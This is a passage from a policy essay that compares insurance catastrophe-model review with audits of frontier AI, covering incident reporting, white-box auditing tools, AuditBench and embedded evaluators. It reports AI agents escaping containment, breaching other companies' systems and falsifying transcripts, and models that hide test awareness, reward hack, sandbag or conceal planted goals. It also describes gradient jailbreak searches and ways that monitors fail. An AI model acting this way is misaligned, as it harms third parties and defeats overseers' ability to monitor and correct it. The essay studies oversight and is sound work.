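The Commission also requires developers to report without delay any difference they discover between the model in use and the one it accepted. If the difference changes the average loss in any zip code by more than 1%, the Commission immediately suspends its acceptance, and the developer normally has 60 days to correct the model before losing acceptance entirely. This rule is much stricter than a typical insurance refiling rule, but it still relies largely on developers to find and report their own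 mistakes.

### What the Florida review costs, and what it leaves uncertain

The current round takes about 20 months, from the publication of the standards to the last scheduled votes in July 2027. Developers need specialists to complete the forms and certifications. The state pays for the Commission's work and has a contract with each member of the Professional Team. Six models met the 2023 standards, and the system is manageable partly because it covers so few products.

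Acceptance is harder to interpret. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and adds that accuracy cannot mean exact agreement with known facts. This is reasonable given how few storms there are to test against, but it makes a finding of accuracy partly circular. If meteorologists share a mistaken belief about future hurricanes, a model can pass because it contains the same mistake. The Commission also reviews each model separately, so two accepted models may give different losses for the same house.

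The procedure depends on the voting members of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, because the Professional Team verifies compliance but does not give an opinion on whether a model is appropriate. The Commission's *Commission Members* (2025) shows that a statistician was chair in January 2025. By November, five of the 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. The Professional Team can explain the science to the remaining members, but without a meteorologist they are poorly placed to challenge the team about hurricanes.

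Industry influence is another possible weakness, because developers know more about these models than anyone else. At a meeting in 2007, the Commission rejected nearly all the changes that private modelling companies had proposed, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007). This is somewhat reassuring, but it is only one meeting from almost two decades ago, and a panel can reject changes and still depend on developers to understand the subject.

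### California's wildfire models

California took a different approach in the rules for reviewing wildfire models that it adopted in December 2024. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*, the state's insurance department specifies in advance what information about a model an insurer must include when it applies for a rate that relies on the model.

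The first review covered a model from Verisk, a company whose hurricane model Florida also reviews. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025), the review ran from February to July 2025. A state official, the Model Advisor, held 13 sessions with the company and public participants to go through the model's fire simulation, damage estimates, financial calculations and software. The official also chose test cases to see how the model's results changed with vegetation, building features and policy terms. A week later the department issued a second determination, for a model from Karen Clark & Company.

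| | Florida, hurricanes | California, wildfires |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the reviewers | Does the model meet every published standard? | What must insurers disclose about the model? |
| Who reviews the confidential material | Professional Team, Commission members and state staff | The Model Advisor, with public participants in the sessions |
| What the public sees | The submission without trade secrets, once the model has passed | The required information, once an insurer applies for a rate that relies on the model |
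| How long the result lasts | Until a fixed date, unless the Commission suspends it | Four years, unless the model changes substantively |

Before California adopted its rules, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2024) objected that they set no uniform standards, did not require the state to approve a model, and made the process voluntary. The California Department of Insurance (2025) confirms that the procedure is voluntary.

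The other objections are partly right. The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) now gives reviewers common technical guidelines and test cases, and in the Verisk notice the department concludes that the required information establishes that the model meets the regulatory standards. That is nearly a favourable verdict, but the department held nothing like Florida's vote on each standard, and a reader can't tell from the notice how close the model came to failing. California can still refuse an insurer's proposed rate, and outsiders may eventually see material that Florida would keep secret permanently.

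Both states demand more for models of rare disasters than a department usually demands for car insurance. A car insurance reviewer may also read a model's rules, but can use later claims to resolve some doubts. Reviewers of a disaster model have to judge whether its simulated storms or fires are realistic, because plausible output alone is weak evidence.

### Incident reports as claims data

Frontier AI developers' nearest equivalent to an insurer's claims file is a record of incidents, cases in which a model caused harm or behaved in a way its developer did not intend.

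California and New York have begun to require incident reports in the same laws that require companies to publish safety documents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers.

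California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

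A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would often fall outside this definition. Any incident with a model trained on less than 10^26 operations would also fall outside it, however capable the model, because the law only encourages developers to report such incidents.

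The public will learn little from the individual reports, which are exempt from California's public-records law. Even copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the state must publish an anonymized summary each year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research organization, says it is unclear what consequences a report will have. A reported AI incident need not change anything, whereas an insurer's bad loss experience can lead directly to a new price or a refund.

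### What OpenAI's cases reveal

OpenAI's own disclosures are the most informative public record so far. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorized access to systems at other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The company also introduced an internal process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

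Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of its new cases "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months later. By then the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

The record includes only what the company found and chose to publish. In one case, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). The company explained that it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Outside researchers then found traces of the agents elsewhere, Fortune reported. The agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving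 links to help each other with tasks.

An insurer that recorded only new kinds of claims, and left out those that resembled earlier ones, could not estimate how often any kind occurs. An actuary would see the same problem in OpenAI's explanation.

### The missing count of exposures

To calculate an incident rate, an evaluator needs to know how much the model was used. If one company has 10 incidents in a million agent runs and another has 20 in 10 million, the second has twice as many incidents but a fifth of the rate. California's report form has fields for the date, a description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not for how many times the company used the model.

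Companies do have such figures. According to AiNews, OpenAI uses one of its models to monitor tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in a scan of 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000, which is a rare published count with a denominator. Anthropic later admitted it had missed a fourth. A policyholder whose house burns down will normally file a claim, but an AI developer has to search for incidents, so the count depends on how well it searches.

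Even with a good denominator, OpenAI's 19 cases would be a small sample. By the formula behind the 1,082-claim standard, 19 independent events give a rate only to within about 38% at 90% confidence. The cases may also not be independent, since many agents from one training run or test could misbehave together, just as one storm can damage thousands of houses.

The definitions are inconsistent too. The OECD has an international database that classifies events from news articles. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) counts the July escapes as an incident. Another entry, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), classifies a weakness in OpenAI's web-browsing agents as a "hazard" because nobody had yet reported actual harm from it. OpenAI has its own severity ratings, and California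 counts almost nothing below death or injury. A trend in any of these records could come from a change in the models, in press coverage or in a company's policy.

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows why it is hard to compare companies. Of the 24 incidents it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that describes its incidents in detail will contribute more of them, so these counts are poor evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often. METR also found that the published details were often too thin to grade or interpret an incident with confidence.

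Better reporting cannot fill the last gap. The outcomes that worry legislators most, such as a model helping to cause mass deaths, have no loss record from which to estimate a rate. A few years without such an event are weak evidence of how often it will happen, because models change rapidly and the event might happen only once in several decades. Hurricane modellers at least have more than a century of storm records, and the physics of storms does not change from year to year.

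Smaller incidents can still provide evidence about rare outcomes. An agent that escapes its test environment has taken one of the steps that a far more serious loss of control would require, much as a weak hurricane provides data on how roofs fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. Because smaller incidents are informative too, there is good reason to collect reports well below California's threshold. But nobody yet knows the probability of getting from one step to the next, so a count of escapes can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

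### Whether Florida's procedure could work for AI

Regulators can't check predictions about the worst AI risks against outcomes, so the Florida review is a better guide than the ordinary rate filing. Much of that review could be adapted for AI. A public body could publish standards, send specialists to a developer's offices, supervise tests on the exact version the developer plans to release, and vote in public. Reviewers who work on the premises don't need to take a copy of the weights, which partly answers the objection about secrecy and theft.

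Giving an AI regulator Florida's power to withhold acceptance would require new law. Binding standards would too, because according to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 sets none for what developers disclose. Reviews would also have to be faster. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a 20-month review would often end after the model had become obsolete. California's five-month review of a wildfire model is closer to what AI would need, though still slow.

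Some of the tests for AI models would have to stay secret. Florida's Commission can publish its invented houses years in advance because a hurricane model does not recognize a test and behave differently, and reviewers can check its code for special treatment of those houses. Neither is true of AI models. However, AI evaluators can run a model through thousands of simulated emergencies in a day, while meteorologists have to wait for hurricanes.

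The hardest part to copy is the content of the standards:

| Florida's standards | What reviewers can rely on | Nearest basis for a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| General | Professional qualifications, documented methods | Much the same |
| Computer | Traceable code, version control, security | Much the same for software, less for learned weights |
| Statistical | Analysis of sensitivity and uncertainty | The same methods, if the tests resemble real use |
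| Actuarial | Policy terms and insured values | Expert estimates of harm, with few losses to check them |
| Vulnerability | Engineering knowledge of how buildings fail | Computer security and knowledge of the systems a model can reach |
| Meteorological | Physics and storm records | No accepted theory of when a model will misbehave |

A Florida reviewer who doubts a simulated storm can check it independently against physics. Meteorologists have measured how winds weaken over land, and a hurricane model that doesn't reproduce this is wrong even if its average losses look reasonable. No comparable science predicts from an AI model's training process or weights how it will act in a situation nobody has tested. A standard such as "the model shall not pursue unintended goals" would state the aim without giving reviewers a way to check whether a model meets it.

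The vulnerability standards offer a more practical substitute, since they concern how much damage a storm does if it arrives, however likely it is. Reviewers could similarly ask which systems an AI agent could reach if it misbehaved, what it could copy or delete, and how quickly someone would stop it. Security engineers can test isolation, permissions and emergency shutdowns without predicting the agent's motives. The July escapes show that such barriers can fail even at a leading developer, so reviewers would have to attack them as well as read about them. These tests would cover an agent's direct actions much better than harmful advice, because nobody can take advice back once it is given.

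## What access to the inside of a frontier model adds

No accepted theory lets anyone predict a frontier model's behavior from its weights, but an evaluator who can examine and alter the weights may still find faults that queries miss. Casper and colleagues made this case in 2024. Companies had argued the opposite. Google, for example, said in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

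Since 2024, researchers have planted faults in models and measured which tools find them. In one broad comparison, tools that only exchange text with the model did best, so arguing for inside access now requires more care.

### The case against black-box audits

Besides the limits of finite testing, Casper and colleagues point to several problems that more queries would not solve.

An evaluator who sees only the final answer can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from a filter. In that case, the evaluator learns little about how the same model would behave in a product without that filter.

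Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, because a language model's account of its reasoning often doesn't match what it computed. A failed test also gives few clues to the cause. The developer can train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying flaw, as happened when Anthropic trained models on fictional dilemmas like those in its test.

Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box methods were competitive, particularly for attacking language models. They recommended combining black-box and white-box methods because the two find different failures.

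### What each kind of access permits

| Access | What the evaluator can do | An error that queries can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the model | A harmful answer to a prompt nobody would think to write |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy of the model further | Knowledge that the model has but does not show |
| Internal activity | Measure or alter the numbers the model computes as it answers | A model that recognises a test without mentioning it |
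| Training data | Search for test questions and harmful or planted documents | A good score that comes from memorised answers |
| Internal test results | Compare them with what the company published | An unfavourable result that the company left out |

A gradient measures how much an output would change if each input changed slightly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 200,000 ways to change one word of a 20-word prompt, and an evaluator who can only query the model has to try them one at a time. An evaluator with the weights can use the gradient to estimate the effect of all 200,000 in one calculation, test the most promising few, and repeat. The estimates are rough because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount. These searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would have written.

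Outsiders can sometimes use the method indirectly, through other models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on models with public weights and then trying them on the closed ones. An evaluator with the closed model's own weights could develop attacks on it directly, without relying on them to transfer from another model.

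Fine-tuning can show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely withholds it. A model might score 25% on four-choice questions about hacking, the same as guessing. The evaluator trains a copy on 100 of the questions with their answers, then tests it on 1,000 others that rely on different facts. If the copy scores 70%, the original model must already have contained those facts, because the 100 answers can't have taught the copy all of them.

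Developers sometimes try to make a finished model forget hazardous material, a process called unlearning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. Without retraining, both kinds of model might score equally badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but only the kind trained on filtered text would be safe if someone were able to retrain it.

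A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that it computes for each piece of text. The simplest way to read them is with a probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a cutoff. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developer did not intend. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanied this behaviour.

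Probes can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Querying the model can reveal cases of this, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. If no probe can predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is very unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a better probe might still find what the others missed.

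Access to training data helps answer simpler questions, such as whether a model did well on a test because it had already seen the answers. An evaluator can check by searching the data for the test's questions. Casper and colleagues also cite researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Searching the data can't catch everything, because a trait can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

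Code and internal test results mostly help the evaluator avoid wasted effort. Setting up a fine-tuning run properly can take weeks or months, and the developer has usually done it already. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer ran can run different ones. Internal results can also change the evaluator's conclusions. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the public version of a risk report left out.

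### Looking for a fault that someone planted

To find out which of these tools work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one group trains a fault into a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to conceal its aim of reward hacking, and three of the four teams found that aim. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough.

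These games show that people can find a fault a model conceals, but one model and four teams are too few to compare tools reliably. The games are also hard to repeat because suitable auditors are scarce and nobody can play again after learning the answer.

AuditBench uses an AI agent in place of the human teams, and 56 models in place of one. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the visible tests.

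The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. The finished models often confessed when asked, which would have made the behaviours too easy to find, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only good examples of not confessing, and a stronger one also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways to plant them and two ways to suppress confessions give 56 models.

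The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every target in every set-up, or 896 times per tool.

| Set-up | Access needed | Success rate |
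|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing the inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without help | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reading summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
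| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the labels that mark a conversation and has the model continue raw text. This can bring out what the model learned in training without the habits it learned as an assistant. The technique helped only when a second model wrote many varied inputs and ran them all. When the investigator chose its own methods, it did not use text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

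The investigator rarely found one behaviour through ordinary chat but usually found it by making the target model write the user's messages. The target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When it wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated staff from different AI companies, which revealed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped find this behaviour.

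### How the white-box tools did

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools and found that their value depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour and how strongly it had been trained not to confess to it. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools did worse than ordinary chat, by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones.

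Altering activations to encourage honesty did particular damage because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that people can label, worked well in one case, where the target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 using the autoencoder, which pointed to components about AI governance. But two of the black-box tools led to the same finding in 15 of 16 runs.

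The black-box tools clearly did better in this comparison, which is a good reason to doubt that looking inside a model is always the stronger test. But the result doesn't support relying on ordinary black-box access, because the best techniques require control over the raw text the model receives, including the markers that separate one speaker from another. A chat window doesn't give users that control, so a company would have to grant it.

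Their advantage also came mostly from the models trained on documents, whose training material resembles raw text. On those models, text completion found 86.6% of behaviours after the weaker training and 82.6% after the stronger. The hardest targets were trained on conversations and then given the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If faults in future models are as hard to find as they were in these, neither kind of tool is adequate.

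The white-box tools may have performed poorly partly because the investigator made poor use of their output. For a target that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder flagged components about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or a human expert might have made the connection.

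AuditBench also leaves out much of what inside access can include. The investigator could not fine-tune the target, search its training data or read its developer's internal tests. Every target had a planted fault, so the success rates do not measure how often each tool would raise a false alarm. A certifier needs that figure too, because it has to decide whether a model has a fault at all. Even with the best tool and ten guesses per run, the investigator missed the planted fault 42% of the time.

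### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer white-box tool that has done better. The method trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry the information in the activations.

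Agents with this tool beat the alternatives on an automated test of investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal state represented that it was being tested, but its answers did not mention this. Reading the answers alone would not have revealed these cases, which affect how much weight every other test result deserves.

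The training rewards reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a plausible description may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with independent methods, and an evaluator would have to do the same.

Access to earlier versions of a model can also help. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, before and after fine-tuning. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models. An evaluator who receives only the finished weights can't make that comparison.

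### Why the weights are visible but not readable

Every number in a filed gradient boosting machine comes with a condition, such as "under 25 and living in a city centre", so a reviewer can understand any one rule even if the combination is hard to follow. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, and reading them one by one would teach a reviewer almost nothing, because a single weight has no condition attached and its effect depends on the other weights and on the text the model is processing.

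Interpretability researchers have tried to recover something like the missing rules. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

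Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had already made in 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which researchers can measure progress. Two leading teams reached the same conclusion, which is fairly strong evidence that a regulator shouldn't expect a readable version of a frontier model soon.

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If it is right, white-box review will become much easier, but a reviewer who understood a million individual neurons would still not know what the model will do when they interact.

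A monitor that reads activations can also be accurate and still overwhelm its users with false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations involve deception, and the monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the conversations without deception, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. Such a monitor can select conversations for closer review, but a single alarm is not enough reason to fail a model.

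These tools are worth improving further because the alternative may be getting worse. Evaluators now rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

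### What investigators had after the July escape

The investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 shows how little inside access evaluators could have even after a serious incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published reports. Staff from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and could not send queries to the main model involved. OpenAI told them its own researchers no longer could either. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

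Henry concludes that evaluators need to read what a model computes as well as what it writes. The incident supports that only in part. According to OpenAI, its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time. So a tool that reads only text might have been enough if the company had switched it on. The clearest lesson is that a developer should keep any model involved in a serious incident available for testing, since no method works on a model that nobody can run.

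Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws a different lesson from the incident, that evaluators have to be present while a company builds and uses a model. Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its public release, but the July agents escaped much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. Neither black-box nor white-box tests of a finished model would reveal whether they do.

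### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies endorsed this idea. They committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The arrangements that followed vary a good deal:

| Company and evaluator | Scope | What the evaluator may publish |
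|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR employees in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools | Its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal use | Reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Its independent assessment of those evaluations |

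Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were given access and that Anthropic has the right to require redactions.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo will look for this during training, in tests and in everyday use inside OpenAI, and will ask whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's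 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, which is to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks it may satisfy the looser promise companies made in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

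Both criticisms concern how much the evaluators can see, but the terms on which they work may matter just as much. In September more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the nature of their access, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. Anthropic's right to require redactions is in tension with full editorial control, though how much this matters will depend on how Anthropic uses the right.

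All of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, which the European Commission doesn't need when it evaluates a model under the AI Act.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies have a serious reason to restrict access to weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards, and the company can't take them back. Details of training methods are also valuable to competitors. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

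The main reply is that evaluators can use the weights without holding a copy. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this. An evaluator could use an interface that runs white-box tests on the company's computers and returns the results. Or the evaluator could develop tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real ones. Evaluators who need more freedom could work in a secure room on the company's premises, as Florida's hurricane reviewers do when they read confidential code. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors for on-site visits to nuclear facilities, which are at least as sensitive as an AI company's premises.

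An interface needs careful design, because some harmless-looking results reveal the weights. Part of a model's computation multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce y = Wx. If an evaluator can set the first number in x to 1 and all the others to 0, then y is exactly the first column of W. Repeating this for each position recovers the whole table, so a table with 4,000 columns takes only 4,000 requests. A company therefore has good reason to refuse some requests, but if it can refuse any request on security grounds, it can also block an embarrassing test. Casper and colleagues suggest having someone adjudicate these disputes, and OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include a process for resolving them.

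The risk to trade secrets is a weaker objection to giving auditors access when auditors are compared with employees. Hundreds of staff already know how a company trains its models, and Casper and colleagues note that AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Auditors could be a smaller risk than employees if contracts and professional rules bind them, as in finance. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Casper and colleagues concede that without outside legal structures, a company may find it harder to enforce its rules on visiting auditors than on its own staff.

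Even when secrecy is justified, it prevents the public from checking a conclusion against the evidence behind it. Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This is a sensible compromise because readers who learn that an evaluator could not examine a certain model can give the verdict less weight, and the company reveals no technical secrets.

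### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois has made part of this a legal duty. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry.

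The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2028, they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result.

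The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published, but the company may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These terms closely resemble Florida's. They address much of the objection about leaks without letting a company withhold a document merely because it is confidential.

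The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the Act's requirements, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain the methods and information behind the findings. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. An Illinois official may therefore have to rely on an auditor the company chose and paid, while a Florida commissioner who votes on a hurricane model can see its trade secrets.

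The audit is also limited because, as NYU Stern describes it, the auditor confirms that a company complies with its own standards. An insurer has to meet a standard that the state wrote. If an AI company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it widely, the auditor can ask for the records and check the dates. If the company promises only a vague assessment, it can pass with a weak one.

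Other governments are considering more demanding versions. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers, which would reduce the developers' influence over who can audit them. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

It is not yet settled how much inside access an Illinois auditor will get. The Act does not mention running the model, fine-tuning it or reading its activations. A developer could argue that an auditor needs only documents to check compliance, and an auditor could reply that a company which promises effective safeguards has to let someone try to break them.
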